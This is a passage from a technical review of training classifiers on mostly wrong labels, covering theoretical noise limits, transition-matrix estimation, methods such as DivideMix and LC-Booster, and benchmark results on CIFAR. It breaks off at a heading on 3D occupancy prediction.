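Rolnick and colleagues argue that networks can tolerate so many wrong labels because random labels largely cancel out. Training adjusts the network after each batch of examples, using the average of the changes computed from the individual labels. The changes from random labels point in all directions, so averaging leaves mainly the consistent effect of the slight surplus of correct labels. Larger batches average over more labels and should therefore help, and in the experiments they did. The researchers also simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels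 with their exact average effect. Accuracy then did not fall at all as the noise increased.

These results depend on the number of clean examples staying fixed while the dataset grows. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and 10,000 when there were 50. The total number of examples rose from 22,000 to 510,000, or 23 times. This is close to the increase given by the formula for the required dataset size. If a is the number of random labels per clean one, s is 1/(1 + a), so going from 10 to 50 should multiply the total by (51/11)², or about 21.5.

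A benchmark that corrupts an existing dataset differs because each wrong label replaces a correct one. A fixed set of 22,000 digits with 10 random labels per clean one contains the 2,000 clean labels that the network needs. With 50 random labels per clean one, the same set contains about 430 clean labels, far short of the 10,000 needed at that noise level. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than adding wrong ones. Their 91 percent figure therefore does not predict what happens when someone corrupts 90 percent of a driving dataset without collecting more drives.

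Most of their noisy examples were repeats of the same images. Each image appeared once with its correct label and many times with random ones, so on average the correct label appeared only one more time than each other label for that image. With 100 random labels for each correct one, some wrong label was often more frequent by chance. To see whether the repetition made the task easier, they took 2,500 clean examples from MNIST and compared noisy examples that repeated those images with noisy examples that used new ones. The results were nearly identical, but MNIST has too few images to repeat the comparison at 100 to 1.

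Two further experiments varied the type of noise. The first used 20 random labels per clean one on MNIST and concentrated the wrong labels in certain classes. Accuracy stayed close to that under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. Whether the most common wrong class resembled the true one made little difference. The second added examples to CIFAR-10 from outside its ten classes. Photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, did about half as much damage as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, and random pixels did none.

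In all of these experiments, every image in a class had the same probability of receiving each wrong label, so none of them tested errors that depend on how an individual image looks.

### When the errors favour one wrong class

Priebe and colleagues tested a pattern in which mislabelled examples from each of ten classes always get the label of the next class. This lowers the limit from 90 to 50 percent, because all of the errors go to one other class. Networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 came close to this limit.

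Unequal error rates can do harm even below 50 percent. For two classes, Priebe and colleagues cite an older result in which ignoring unequal noise rates α and β multiplies the lowest achievable error by

1 + 2|α − β|/(1 − 2 max(α, β))

With noise rates of 10 and 40 percent, the factor is 4. If the best possible classifier is wrong on 2 percent of inputs because some are ambiguous, ignoring the noise could raise the error to 8 percent. If no input is ambiguous, the lowest achievable error is zero, and ignoring the noise does not raise it.

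Zhu and colleagues show that when every input clearly belongs to one class, the best classifier stays the same as long as the true label is the most common one for each input, even if error rates differ between inputs. The condition is much stricter when inputs can be ambiguous. The noise is then certain to leave the best classifier unchanged only if, for every input, the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes and stay below the limit. The error rate may still vary between inputs, so distant objects could have more errors than close ones.

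A small labelling bias can change which label is more probable for a nearly ambiguous input. Suppose a shape is a person with probability 0.52 and a post with probability 0.48. If annotators label 10 percent of people as posts and make no other errors, the probability of the label "person" falls to 0.468 and that of "post" rises to 0.532. Distant and partly hidden pedestrians are likely to be this ambiguous.

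### Relative signal strength

To measure how much of the truth survives in the labels of a given input, Zhu and colleagues define its relative signal strength. In the notation used above, it is

min over all classes j of [max q − q(j)] / [max p − p(j)]

The denominator is the most probable class's lead over class j with clean labels. The numerator is the most common noisy label's lead over j. The minimum picks out the class j for which noise has removed the largest share of the lead. A ratio of 0/0 counts as infinite.

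In one of their examples, an input certainly belongs to the second of three classes, and its noisy labels have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The noise cuts the second class's lead over the first from 1 to 0.3, so the relative signal strength is 0.3. If the most common noisy label is wrong, the relative signal strength is 0. Under symmetric noise, it equals s for every input, unless all classes are equally probable. With 20 classes and 90 percent of labels changed to a different class, it is 1/19, which is small but the same for near and distant pedestrians.

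A hypothetical dataset that looks far cleaner has 10,000 labelled objects, including 800 nearby pedestrians and 200 distant ones. Annotators label 70 percent of the distant pedestrians as vegetation and the other 30 percent correctly, and they mislabel 1 percent of all other objects. The images contain enough detail to identify the distant pedestrians as people.

There are 140 wrong labels among the distant pedestrians and 98 among the other objects, so the noise rate is 2.4 percent overall and only 15 percent for pedestrians as a class. But the most common label for distant pedestrians is "vegetation", and their relative signal strength is 0. A model that learns these labels perfectly will classify every distant pedestrian as vegetation, and more data of the same kind will only increase its confidence in that label.

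Testing the model on labels with similar errors would hide the problem, because a worse model would score higher. For the 200 distant pedestrians, a model that predicts "vegetation" matches 140 of the labels, while one that predicts "pedestrian" matches 60.

Zhu and colleagues prove that no cleverer method can be relied on to avoid this. Let ε be the largest share of inputs whose relative signal strength may be at or below some value κ, and let n be the number of noisy examples. For any learning method, there is a problem of this kind on which its expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

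(K − 1)/K × ε + constant/(κ√n)

The second term shrinks as the dataset grows. It shrinks slowly when κ is small, and keeping it constant as κ falls takes a number of examples proportional to 1/κ². When κ equals 1 − 2η, this is again Angluin and Laird's factor. The first term does not depend on n.

This is because two different situations can produce the same data. The distant shapes could be pedestrians whom annotators label as vegetation 70 percent of the time, or bushes that annotators label as pedestrians 30 percent of the time. The images and labels are identical, so any method that uses only them must give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in one. With K possible classes, the safest strategy is to guess at random, which is right once in K times. The factor (K − 1)/K is the error rate of that strategy.

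This is a worst-case result, so a method can still succeed on some such datasets. For example, a rule that replaces "vegetation" with "pedestrian" for small distant shapes would work perfectly in the first world, but we couldn't tell from the noisy labels that it is the right rule.

Zhu and colleagues also show that minimising the number of errors on the noisy labels is nearly the best strategy by this standard. Its unavoidable extra error is at most ε, compared with (K − 1)/K × ε for the ideal method. With 20 classes (K = 20) and 2 percent of inputs out of reach (ε = 0.02), that means at most 2 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for the ideal method. The result assumes that the model comes from a limited family that includes the best classifier for the noisy labels. It doesn't apply to a large network that memorises its training set, but a simple classifier on features learned without the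 noisy labels comes closer to meeting the assumption.

Real human errors may make less of a dataset unlearnable than their rate suggests. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by people, 40 percent of the labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most common label is wrong for at most about 4 percent of the images. They call this a conjecture because they obtained it by comparing two simple classifiers, one trained on clean labels and one on noisy ones. The noise rate in the invented street data is about 17 times lower, but the unlearnable part is only half as large.

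### When the transition matrix can be estimated

Knowing how the errors arise can make up for a wrong majority. Suppose that 60 percent of all people get the label "vegetation" and 40 percent the label "person", whatever they look like and however far away they are. Only 1 percent of vegetation gets the label "person". If p is the probability that an input is a person, the probability of the label "person" is

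0.40p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.39p

An input is more likely than not to be a person when its probability of being labelled "person" exceeds 0.205. A model that knows the transition matrix can therefore answer "person" once about a fifth of the labels for such an input would be "person". In general, if the matrix has an inverse, applying that inverse to the noisy label probabilities gives the clean ones.

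Estimating the matrix of mislabelling rates from noisy labels requires a further assumption, because different rates can produce the same labels. If 70 percent of the labels for a certain kind of image are "person", the image may clearly show a person whom annotators mislabel 30 percent of the time, or it may be ambiguous and the annotators may have made no mistakes.

The usual assumption is that each class has anchor points, which are inputs that certainly belong to it. For an anchor point of the class "person", the noisy label probabilities are the "person" row of the noise transition matrix. The standard method finds the input with the highest estimated probability of the label "person" and uses the estimated label probabilities there as the row. A bad estimate at that input can make the whole row wrong.

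The estimates also improve very slowly when inputs have many dimensions. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* gives the rate as n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of dimensions, and α measures how smoothly the probabilities vary. With α = 1 and only 10 dimensions, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many examples.

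The paper proposes to use a group of inputs instead of a single one. For each class, an algorithm learns to accept the inputs that most reliably carry that class's label, and it must accept at least a minimum share of the data. The frequencies of the labels in the accepted group then give the row of the matrix. The paper offers what it believes are the first guarantees for a limited number of examples. With high probability, the error in each entry is at most

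C × (impurity + selection error) + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m)

The impurity is the smallest possible share of examples from other classes in any group of the required size. The selection error measures how far the algorithm's selection falls short of the best possible one, m is the number of accepted examples, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Quadrupling the number of accepted examples halves the second term, regardless of the number of dimensions. In tests on images of letters and digits, the estimates kept improving as the data grew, while the anchor-point method stopped improving.

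The guarantee holds only if each label is more probable for its own class than for any other. The true label doesn't have to be the most common one within its class. In the example with people and vegetation, 40 percent of people are labelled "person", compared with 1 percent of vegetation, and 99 percent of vegetation is labelled "vegetation", compared with 60 percent of people. The method could therefore recover the matrix even though most people have the wrong label.

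The factor C is 2 divided by the gap between the two highest probabilities of a label across the true classes. For people and vegetation, it is about 5. For 20 classes with 90 percent of labels moved to a different class, the gap is 0.10 − 0.047 and C is 38. An impurity of only 1 percent then allows an error of 0.38, although no entry in the matrix is larger than 0.10. Keeping the impurity term below half the gap would require less than 0.07 percent of the accepted group to belong to other classes. Getting the second term that low with 95 percent confidence would take about 17,000 accepted examples per class. At the limit, the gap is zero and the guarantee no longer bounds the error.

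Rare classes make this worse, as the paper acknowledges. Persons make up about 0.07 percent of the occupied voxels in SemanticKITTI. If 90 percent of the labels on all occupied voxels were switched evenly to the 19 other labels, only about 1 in 700 occupied voxels labelled "person" would be a person. An algorithm would have to start with those labels and find a group of voxels that are almost all persons.

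A more basic difficulty is that the method assumes class-dependent noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The paper notes that this assumption has worked in practice even where errors varied between inputs, but it fails for the distant pedestrians. The algorithm would accept the inputs most reliably labelled "pedestrian", which are the nearby ones. It would then estimate that annotators label 99 percent of pedestrians correctly, and a correction based on that figure would leave the distant ones labelled as vegetation.

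### Assumptions and clean labels that get around the limit

The limits apply to methods that have only noisy labels to learn from. Any fact that rules out one of the two worlds helps. In a recorded drive, for example, a pedestrian who is a distant shape in one frame may walk past the car a few seconds later, where annotators label pedestrians almost perfectly. If software can follow the person from frame to frame, the later label shows what the earlier shape was. This approach relies on an assumption about the tracking instead of the labels, and tracking can also fail.

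Another possibility is to assume that distant pedestrians resemble nearby ones. A model that represents both similarly may apply what it learned from the reliable labels of nearby pedestrians to distant ones. Whether it does depends on the model and the images, and the noisy labels of distant pedestrians will make this harder.

Clean labels need no such assumption. When the error probabilities are known, Van Rooyen and Williamson's rule for dividing a budget between clean and noisy labels is to buy the type with the lowest product of price and the squared size of the corrected loss. By Angluin and Laird's factor, labels with 40 percent errors in a two-class task are worth buying only if they cost less than 1/25 as much as clean ones. With 20 classes and 90 percent of labels moved to a different class, the corresponding limit is 1/361 of the clean price.

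Discounting the labels, however heavily, is not enough when the most common label is wrong and nobody knows how the errors arise. Someone then has to check labels, and random sampling is an inefficient way to choose which ones. Distant pedestrians are 2 percent of the objects in the invented street data, so a random sample of 100 objects has a 13 percent chance of including none, and a sample of 1,000 will include about 20. Sampling by distance, size and visibility finds them sooner, but only if the people choosing the sample already suspect where the labels are bad.

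## Training methods for mostly wrong labels

Most training methods for noisy labels try to keep a large network from memorising wrong labels. On small photographs with evenly spread errors, several work well at noise rates of 80 or 90 percent, but much of their accuracy comes from what the network learns from the images alone.

### Memorisation and early stopping

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, 5,000 per class. Suppose someone redraws 90 percent of the labels from all ten classes. Within each class, 19 percent of the images then have the correct label and 9 percent have each wrong one. A network that recognises the classes perfectly but can't tell the images of one class apart does best by predicting exactly these shares. Its average cross-entropy loss is

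0.19 × ln(1/0.19) + 0.81 × ln(1/0.09) = 2.27

A network that has learned nothing and gives every class a probability of 10 percent has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. Learning all ten classes therefore lowers the loss by only 0.04, while memorising every label would lower it by another 2.27. With clean labels, learning the classes alone would bring the loss to zero.

Networks still tend to learn the classes before they memorise the wrong labels, because correct labels reinforce one another, whereas memorising takes a separate adjustment for each image. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, tracked mislabelled images during plain training. The share that the network assigned to their true class rose at first, then fell to nearly zero as it learned the wrong labels.

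Early stopping ends training before that happens. *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports both the best accuracy that plain training reaches at any point and its average accuracy over the last ten epochs (passes through the training data). CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| Labels redrawn | CIFAR-10: best | CIFAR-10: last | CIFAR-100: best | CIFAR-100: last |
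|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.8 | 82.7 | 62.0 | 61.8 |
| 50% | 79.4 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 37.3 |
| 80% | 62.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 42.7 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 3.5 |

The "best" figures are accuracies at the stopping point that scored highest on clean test images, so early stopping could not have done better in these runs. With 90 percent label noise, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 42.7 percent. The network apparently starts memorising labels before it has learned the features that separate the harder classes.

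An engineer who knows the noise rate can detect memorisation without clean labels. If 80 percent of the labels are wrong, a network that predicts the true classes will agree with at most about 20 percent of them. *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats training accuracy above 20 percent as a sign of memorisation.

### Robust losses

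A loss is symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to a constant A, whatever the model predicts. Mean absolute error is symmetric. Ignoring a factor of 2, it equals 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the recorded label, so its sum over all labels is K − 1. Cross-entropy, −ln p, is not symmetric because its sum over all labels changes with the model's predictions.

If the true label is y and the noise is symmetric with rate η, the average of a symmetric loss over the possible noisy labels is

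(1 − η) loss(y) + η/(K − 1) × (A − loss(y)) = s × loss(y) + constant

where s is again 1 − Kη/(K − 1). Below the theoretical limit, s is positive, so the model that minimises the loss on noisy labels also minimises it on clean ones.

Cross-entropy also tolerates symmetric noise in the ideal case, so the two losses differ in practice in how strongly each example changes the network. The change is proportional to 1 − p with cross-entropy and to p(1 − p) when the loss is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the example's label. When a label contradicts a confident prediction, p is near zero, so with the 1 − p loss the label barely affects the network and is less easily memorised.

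The drawback is slow learning. At the start of training on 100 classes, the model gives every label a probability p of about 0.01, so even correct labels have only a hundredth of their usual effect. Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, is a compromise that multiplies the usual effect by p^q. With q = 0.7 and p = 0.01, this factor is about 0.04.

Robust losses become less effective as noise rises because a correct label on a difficult image also has a low p. The loss gives that label as little weight as a wrong one, and few correct labels remain to raise p. In *CA2C*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues compare methods on CIFAR-100 with a seven-layer network. Two robust losses from 2023, AGCE and ANL, reach 59 and 60 percent accuracy with 20 percent symmetric noise, but only 27 and 23 percent with 80 percent noise. Plain training reaches 35 and 4 percent at the same two noise levels.

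### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

Forward correction uses the transition matrix to convert the model's class probabilities into label probabilities, and then compares those with the recorded label. For a label k, the loss is

−ln [p(1) T(1, k) + … + p(K) T(K, k)]

In the class-dependent matrix from the beginning, annotators label a quarter of person voxels "empty". Suppose the model predicts a voxel is probably a person, but its label is "empty".

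| True class | Model's probability | Chance of the label "empty" | Product | Probability given the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Person | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.57 |
| Empty | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.149 | 0.42 |

The products add up to 0.353, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Training then moves the model's probabilities toward those values. Ordinary cross-entropy would instead move them toward 0 for "person" and 1 for "empty". If the model already gave "person" a probability of 98 percent, the corrected value would be 96 percent, so the label would barely change the model's prediction.

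*Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the point at which the correction favours another class over the recorded one. For symmetric noise in which a corrupted label always changes to a different class, the model must assign the other class more than (1 − η)(K − 1)/η times the probability of the recorded one, where η is the noise rate and K is the number of classes. With ten classes, this ratio is 36 at 20 percent noise and 2.25 at 80 percent. At 90 percent, the theoretical limit for ten classes, the ratio is 1 and the label has no effect.

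The method assumes class-dependent noise and a known or well-estimated matrix, which is hard to obtain for rare classes. Even an exact matrix doesn't prevent memorisation. With ten classes and 80 percent noise, a network that is certain of the true class gives a particular wrong label a probability of 8.9 percent. If it memorises that label by becoming certain of the wrong class, the probability rises to 20 percent and the loss falls. In tests with the exact matrix, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80 percent noise was 68.4 percent after full training and 72.0 percent with early stopping. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 24.9 and 27.8 percent.

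The 2026 paper adds a second loss, SPMR, to counter this. SPMR pushes the network toward the most probable class in the last column whenever that class differs from the recorded label. The push grows with that class's lead over the runner-up, so near-ties have little effect. Adding SPMR raised accuracy after full training on CIFAR-10 by 7.0 points, to 75.4 percent. Forward correction with early stopping and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, came within two points of that.

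### Keeping the low-loss examples

Because networks learn common patterns first, correctly labelled examples tend to have a lower loss early in training. DivideMix, a method from 2020 that many later ones build on, uses this to sort the training set:

1. Two networks train briefly on all the labels.
2. For each network, the software fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses of all examples. An example counts as clean if it probably belongs to the curve with the lower losses.
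3. Each network trains on the other network's selection, so that it doesn't simply reinforce its own mistakes.
4. Clean examples keep their labels. The method discards the labels of all other examples and uses the average prediction of the two networks instead.
5. Mixup blends the images and their labels in pairs, which makes individual labels harder to memorise.

Treating the remaining examples as unlabelled in this way is semi-supervised learning. It works only if most of the selected examples are correctly labelled and there are enough of them for the model to learn every class. With 90 percent of labels redrawn, CIFAR-10 still has about 950 correctly labelled images per class, but CIFAR-100 has only about 55. At that noise level, DivideMix ended training with 75.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 31.0 percent on CIFAR-100. With 80 percent redrawn, it reached 92.9 and 59.6 percent.

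A later version of DivideMix with stronger augmentation (random changes to the images, such as crops and colour shifts) reached 91.8 and 40.9 percent accuracy at a 90 percent noise rate. Better use of the images thus closed most of the gap on CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues' LC-Booster enlarges the clean set instead. About halfway through training, it relabels every image for which the two networks' average prediction is confident enough, then repeats the selection with the new labels. It reached 92.6 and 48.1 percent at a noise rate of 90 percent.

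Wang and colleagues support the relabelling with a theorem. Let ρ be the probability that an image from another class gets the label c. If an image's probability of being labelled c exceeds (1 + ρ)/2, its true class is more likely than not to be c. The theorem is correct but doesn't apply at this noise rate. With 90 percent of labels redrawn over ten classes, ρ is 0.09 and the threshold is 0.545, but even a perfectly clear image has only a 0.19 probability of getting its correct label. The networks can be more confident than that because they have trained on the selected examples, but the theorem doesn't show whether that confidence is justified, and relabelling makes the error permanent if they are confidently wrong.

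### Weighting examples with a trusted set

A method can test whether learning from noisy examples improves results on a small trusted set of verified examples, instead of judging the noisy examples by their loss. "Learning to reweight", or L2R, makes a trial update on a batch of noisy examples and measures the loss on the trusted set. It then calculates how that loss would change if each noisy example had slightly more weight. Examples that would lower the loss get a positive weight in the actual update, and the others get zero weight.

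Reweighting requires a trusted set that resembles the data the system will be used on. At high noise rates, most examples get little or no weight, so the network has little to learn from. With 1,000 trusted images, L2R reached only 35.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 80 percent noise.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) extended the method and reached 75.5 percent, again with ten trusted images per class, and 62.1 percent with one per class. In their version, the trial update also determines whether training uses an image's recorded label or the network's own prediction. The method also mixes trusted images with the others and penalises the network when its predictions for two altered versions of an image differ.

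They tested these parts by adding them one at a time. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 80 percent noise.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weighting only (L2R) | 33.5% |
| + choice between label and prediction | 36.0% |
| + stronger augmentation | 37.0% |
| + mixing of images | 61.8% |
| + consistent predictions | 75.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the last two steps. Removing label selection from the complete method lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points, to 74.0 percent. Each part's apparent contribution depends on the order in which the parts are added, but weighting alone clearly adds little accuracy at this noise rate.

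### Candidate labels and excluded classes

A network can be trained on statements about which class an image does not belong to, which are less likely to be wrong than ordinary labels. Suppose 80 percent of the labels in CIFAR-100 have been changed to another class, and a program picks a random class other than the recorded one for each image. The chance that it picks the true class is 0.8/99, or about 0.8 percent. A statement such as "this is not a tractor" is therefore right more than 99 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the recorded label. But each statement rules out only one of 100 classes, so the network needs many more of them to learn.

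Negative learning uses the loss −ln(1 − p) to lower the probability of an excluded class. Partial-label learning raises the probabilities of a set of candidate classes that should include the true one. Sheng and colleagues combine the two methods using two networks, which both train briefly on the recorded labels. The first network's two most probable classes then become candidates for the second network, and the second network supplies classes for the first to exclude. The method counts how often each class has been a candidate for an image and gives the most weight to the most frequent one.

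The published algorithm does not use the recorded labels after the initial phase, so it depends on that phase to produce networks whose top two guesses usually include the true class. This is doubtful at 90 percent noise on 100 classes, where plain training never gets above about 10 percent accuracy. At 80 percent noise, the method reached 41.0 percent accuracy, compared with 4.4 percent for plain training.

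Sun and colleagues' method, Jo-SNC, uses these techniques only for images that look mislabelled. It compares each image's label with the network's prediction for that image and its predictions for similar images. Images that appear to belong to another known class are given candidate labels, and images that appear to belong to no known class are given classes to rule out. The rest keep their labels. Jo-SNC reached 43.5 percent accuracy at 80 percent label noise.

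### A simple classifier on pretrained features

A network that never sees the noisy labels can't memorise them. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a network already trained on other data or without labels and, without training it further, use it to turn each image into a list of numbers (its features). They then fit a logistic regression to the features and the noisy labels, with no method for handling noise, and choose its settings by cross-validation on the same noisy labels. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with always-moved labels.

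| Source of the features | Clean labels | 80% noise | 85% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 41.4% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 10.3% |
| Network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs | 90.2% | 82.0% | 74.0% | 10.8% |
| Network trained on CIFAR images without labels | 92.5% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 10.1% |
| DINOv2, trained on a large image collection without labels | 99.3% | 95.5% | 76.9% | 10.1% |

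When 90 percent of the labels are wrong, accuracy falls to chance, as theory predicts for ten classes. The network trained on unlabelled CIFAR images is the most informative case because it uses no outside data. Combined with a simple classifier, it reaches 89.1 percent accuracy when 80 percent of the labels are wrong.

The approach fails if the features don't separate the classes, as with raw pixels. It also loses much of its advantage if you then adjust the whole network on the noisy labels, which is the usual way to adapt a pretrained model. When Zhu and colleagues adjusted the whole network in a small version of DINOv2, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 96.1 to 98.2 percent with clean labels but fell from 91.1 to 67.4 percent with the noisiest human labels in CIFAR-10N.

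Robust losses make little difference when the features are fixed. With the full DINOv2 features and the same human labels, cross-entropy reached 95.7 percent, the mean absolute error 95.6 percent and another symmetric loss 96.7 percent.

### Results at 80 and 90 percent noise

The table below gives results for evenly spread noise. The figures for plain training, DivideMix and LC-Booster come from Wang and colleagues and are averages over the last ten epochs. The figures for generalised cross-entropy and the trusted-set method come from Zhang and colleagues (2019). The other results come from the papers that describe the methods. Results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest. A dash means that this comparison has no figure for that combination.

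| Method and year | Stated noise | Selected labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Clean labels | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (2022 test) | 80% | Redrawn | 26.1 | 8.8 | None | None |
| Plain training (2022 test) | 90% | Redrawn | 16.8 | 3.5 | None | None |
| Generalised cross-entropy (2018) | 80% | Uniform, convention unclear | 67.9 | 47.7 | None | None |
| Trusted-set weighting and relabelling (2019) | 80% | Uniform, convention unclear | 93.7 | 75.5 | 10 per class | None |
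| DivideMix (2020) | 80% | Redrawn | 92.9 | 59.6 | None | None |
| DivideMix (2020) | 90% | Redrawn | 75.4 | 31.0 | None | None |
| LC-Booster (2022) | 80% | Redrawn | 94.4 | 66.5 | None | None |
| LC-Booster (2022) | 90% | Redrawn | 92.6 | 48.1 | None | None |
| Linear classifier, CIFAR features (2024) | 80% | Always moved | 89.1 | – | None | CIFAR images without labels |
| Linear classifier, DINOv2 features (2024) | 80% | Always moved | 95.5 | – | None | Outside images without labels |
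| CA2C (2025) | 80% | Always moved | – | 41.0 | None | None |
| Jo-SNC (2026) | 80% | Redrawn | – | 43.5 | None | None |
| Forward correction with SPMR (2026) | 80% | Always moved | 75.4 | – | 1,000 images for choosing settings, and the exact matrix | None |

Replacing 90 percent of CIFAR-10's labels with random draws from all ten classes leaves 19 percent correct, because some draws match the original label. Changing 80 percent of the labels to a different class leaves 20 percent correct. LC-Booster's 92.6 percent accuracy at "90 percent noise" is therefore best compared with the linear classifiers' accuracy at "80 percent", which is 95.5 percent if they can use outside images and 89.1 percent if they can't.

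The CIFAR-100 figures from 2025 and 2026 are lower than those from 2022, but they don't show that methods have become worse, because the same method can score very differently in different papers. At 80 percent noise, DivideMix reaches 59.6 percent in the comparison by Wang and colleagues and 29.0 percent in the one by Sheng and colleagues, probably mainly because the latter uses a seven-layer network. A figure from one paper is therefore a poor guide to how a method would rank in another.

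The same method can produce considerably different results on the same benchmark. Sun and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on CA2C, reran it with its published code and default settings and got 33.6 percent instead of the original 41.0. The 7.4-point drop is larger than Jo-SNC's 2.5-point lead over CA2C's original figure.

Jo-SNC also leads in only one setting. In a variant of the test that adds images from unknown classes, it reaches 41.1 percent at 80 percent noise. Sheng and colleagues report 42.6 percent there for SED, a 2024 method that Sun and colleagues don't include in their comparison. At 20 percent symmetric noise and at 40 percent class-dependent noise, CA2C's original figures are higher than Jo-SNC's in both versions of the test.

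### Human errors and web images

The next table compares evenly spread noise with errors that depend on an image's appearance, as human errors often do. The linear classifiers in the table come from Zhu and colleagues, who tested them on the noisiest human labels in CIFAR-10N. Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested their trusted-set method on labels from a network that was trained on only part of the data and made many mistakes.

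| Method | Dataset | 40% uniform | 80% uniform | Errors that follow appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, DINOv2 features | CIFAR-10 | 99.1 | 95.5 | 95.7 (40% wrong, human) |
| Linear classifier, CIFAR features | CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 89.1 | 87.8 (40% wrong, human) |
| Trusted-set method | CIFAR-10 | 95.9 | 93.7 | 88.3 (34% wrong, network) |
| Trusted-set method | CIFAR-100 | 80.2 | 75.5 | 73.7 (37% wrong, network) |

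In three of the four rows, such errors at rates of 34 to 40 percent did more damage than uniform noise at 80 percent, and in the fourth they did about as much. Artificial instance-dependent noise can be even worse. At a noise rate of 50 percent, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features reached 74.7 percent accuracy with instance-dependent noise and 99.1 percent with uniform noise.

Web images add open-set noise, which a transition matrix between the known classes can't describe. Web datasets with known noise rates are also much less noisy than the extreme benchmarks. About 8 percent of labels are wrong in Animal-10N, which contains images of easily confused animals, and about 20 percent are wrong in Food101N, which contains food photographs.

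In two tables by Sheng and colleagues, the ranking of methods on artificial label noise largely carries over to web images. The tables list 17 methods, including plain training, both on CIFAR-100 with 80 percent symmetric noise and on web images of aircraft, birds and cars. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. Methods that do very badly on the artificial test also tend to do badly on web images, and the same three methods lead on both.

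This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the three leading methods come from the same research group and much of the correlation depends on the highest- and lowest-scoring methods. Among the nine methods that score between 20 and 35 percent on the artificial test, the rank correlation is only 0.37. DivideMix reaches 29.0 percent accuracy on the artificial test, almost twice the 15.2 percent of Co-teaching, an earlier method that selects low-loss examples, but both reach 80.4 percent on the web images.

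A method can also lower accuracy when there is little label noise. On Food101N, plain training reached 84.5 percent accuracy, Co-teaching 61.9 percent and CA2C 86.8 percent. Co-teaching discards a preset share of high-loss examples, and many of those may be correctly labeled but unusual. The artificial test at 80 percent noise did not predict this drop, since Co-teaching beat plain training there by more than ten points.

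Pretraining also helps with human and web labels. On CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with human labels, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features reached 83.2 percent. The best of four specialised methods on the public leaderboard reached 73.8 percent without those features. (The "CIFAR100N" in the papers by Sheng and Sun and their colleagues is a different dataset with artificial noise.) On a subset of WebVision, a large collection of web images, pretraining without labels raised DivideMix from 76.3 to 79.4 percent.

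### How much the labels still contribute

One objection to results at 90 percent noise is that the methods succeed by ignoring the labels, so the results may mostly reflect semi-supervised learning. DivideMix discards most of the labels, CA2C stops using them after the initial phase, and the pretrained features are learned without them.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this by comparing their trusted-set method with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that they improved with their own penalty for inconsistent predictions. Both methods received ten trusted labels per class. MixMatch received the remaining images without labels, while the trusted-set method also received their noisy labels, at a noise rate of 80 percent.

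| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels and unlabelled images | 94.5% | 67.3% |
| Trusted labels and noisy labels | 93.7% | 75.2% |

The noisy labels were useless or slightly harmful on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 they added 8 points and still helped at a noise rate of 95 percent. CIFAR-10 has ten well-separated classes, so a few trusted labels are enough to identify the groups of similar images that the network finds by itself. The hundred classes in CIFAR-100, many of them alike, are harder to separate without more labels, so even mostly wrong ones help.

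Without a trusted set, no method can discard the labels completely, because nothing else connects a group of similar images with a class name. But a few clean labels are more useful than many noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, the improved MixMatch reached 94.5 percent accuracy with 100 clean labels, while LC-Booster reached 92.6 percent with 50,000 labels, 90 percent of them redrawn. On CIFAR-100, 1,000 clean labels gave 67.3 percent, compared with LC-Booster's 48.1 percent. Differences between the networks may explain part of the gap, but MixMatch still reached 57.6 percent with a much smaller network.

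These results fit the previous section's rough estimate that, when 90 percent of labels are redrawn, 100 noisy labels are about as useful as one clean label. By that estimate, 50,000 noisy labels would be about as useful as 500 clean ones. The objection is therefore largely right for CIFAR-10 and partly right for CIFAR-100.

Semi-supervised learning depends on images of the same class looking alike and on having enough of them, which matters for tasks other than CIFAR. CIFAR provides hundreds or thousands of centred pictures per class, in equal numbers. DivideMix and LC-Booster also include a penalty that keeps the average prediction close to a class distribution fixed in advance. An equal share for every class is correct for CIFAR, but for a street scene an engineer would have to know the true, very unequal shares. A method that relies on groups of similar examples would also have very few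 people to group in a street scene.

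## The 90 percent test in 3D occupancy prediction

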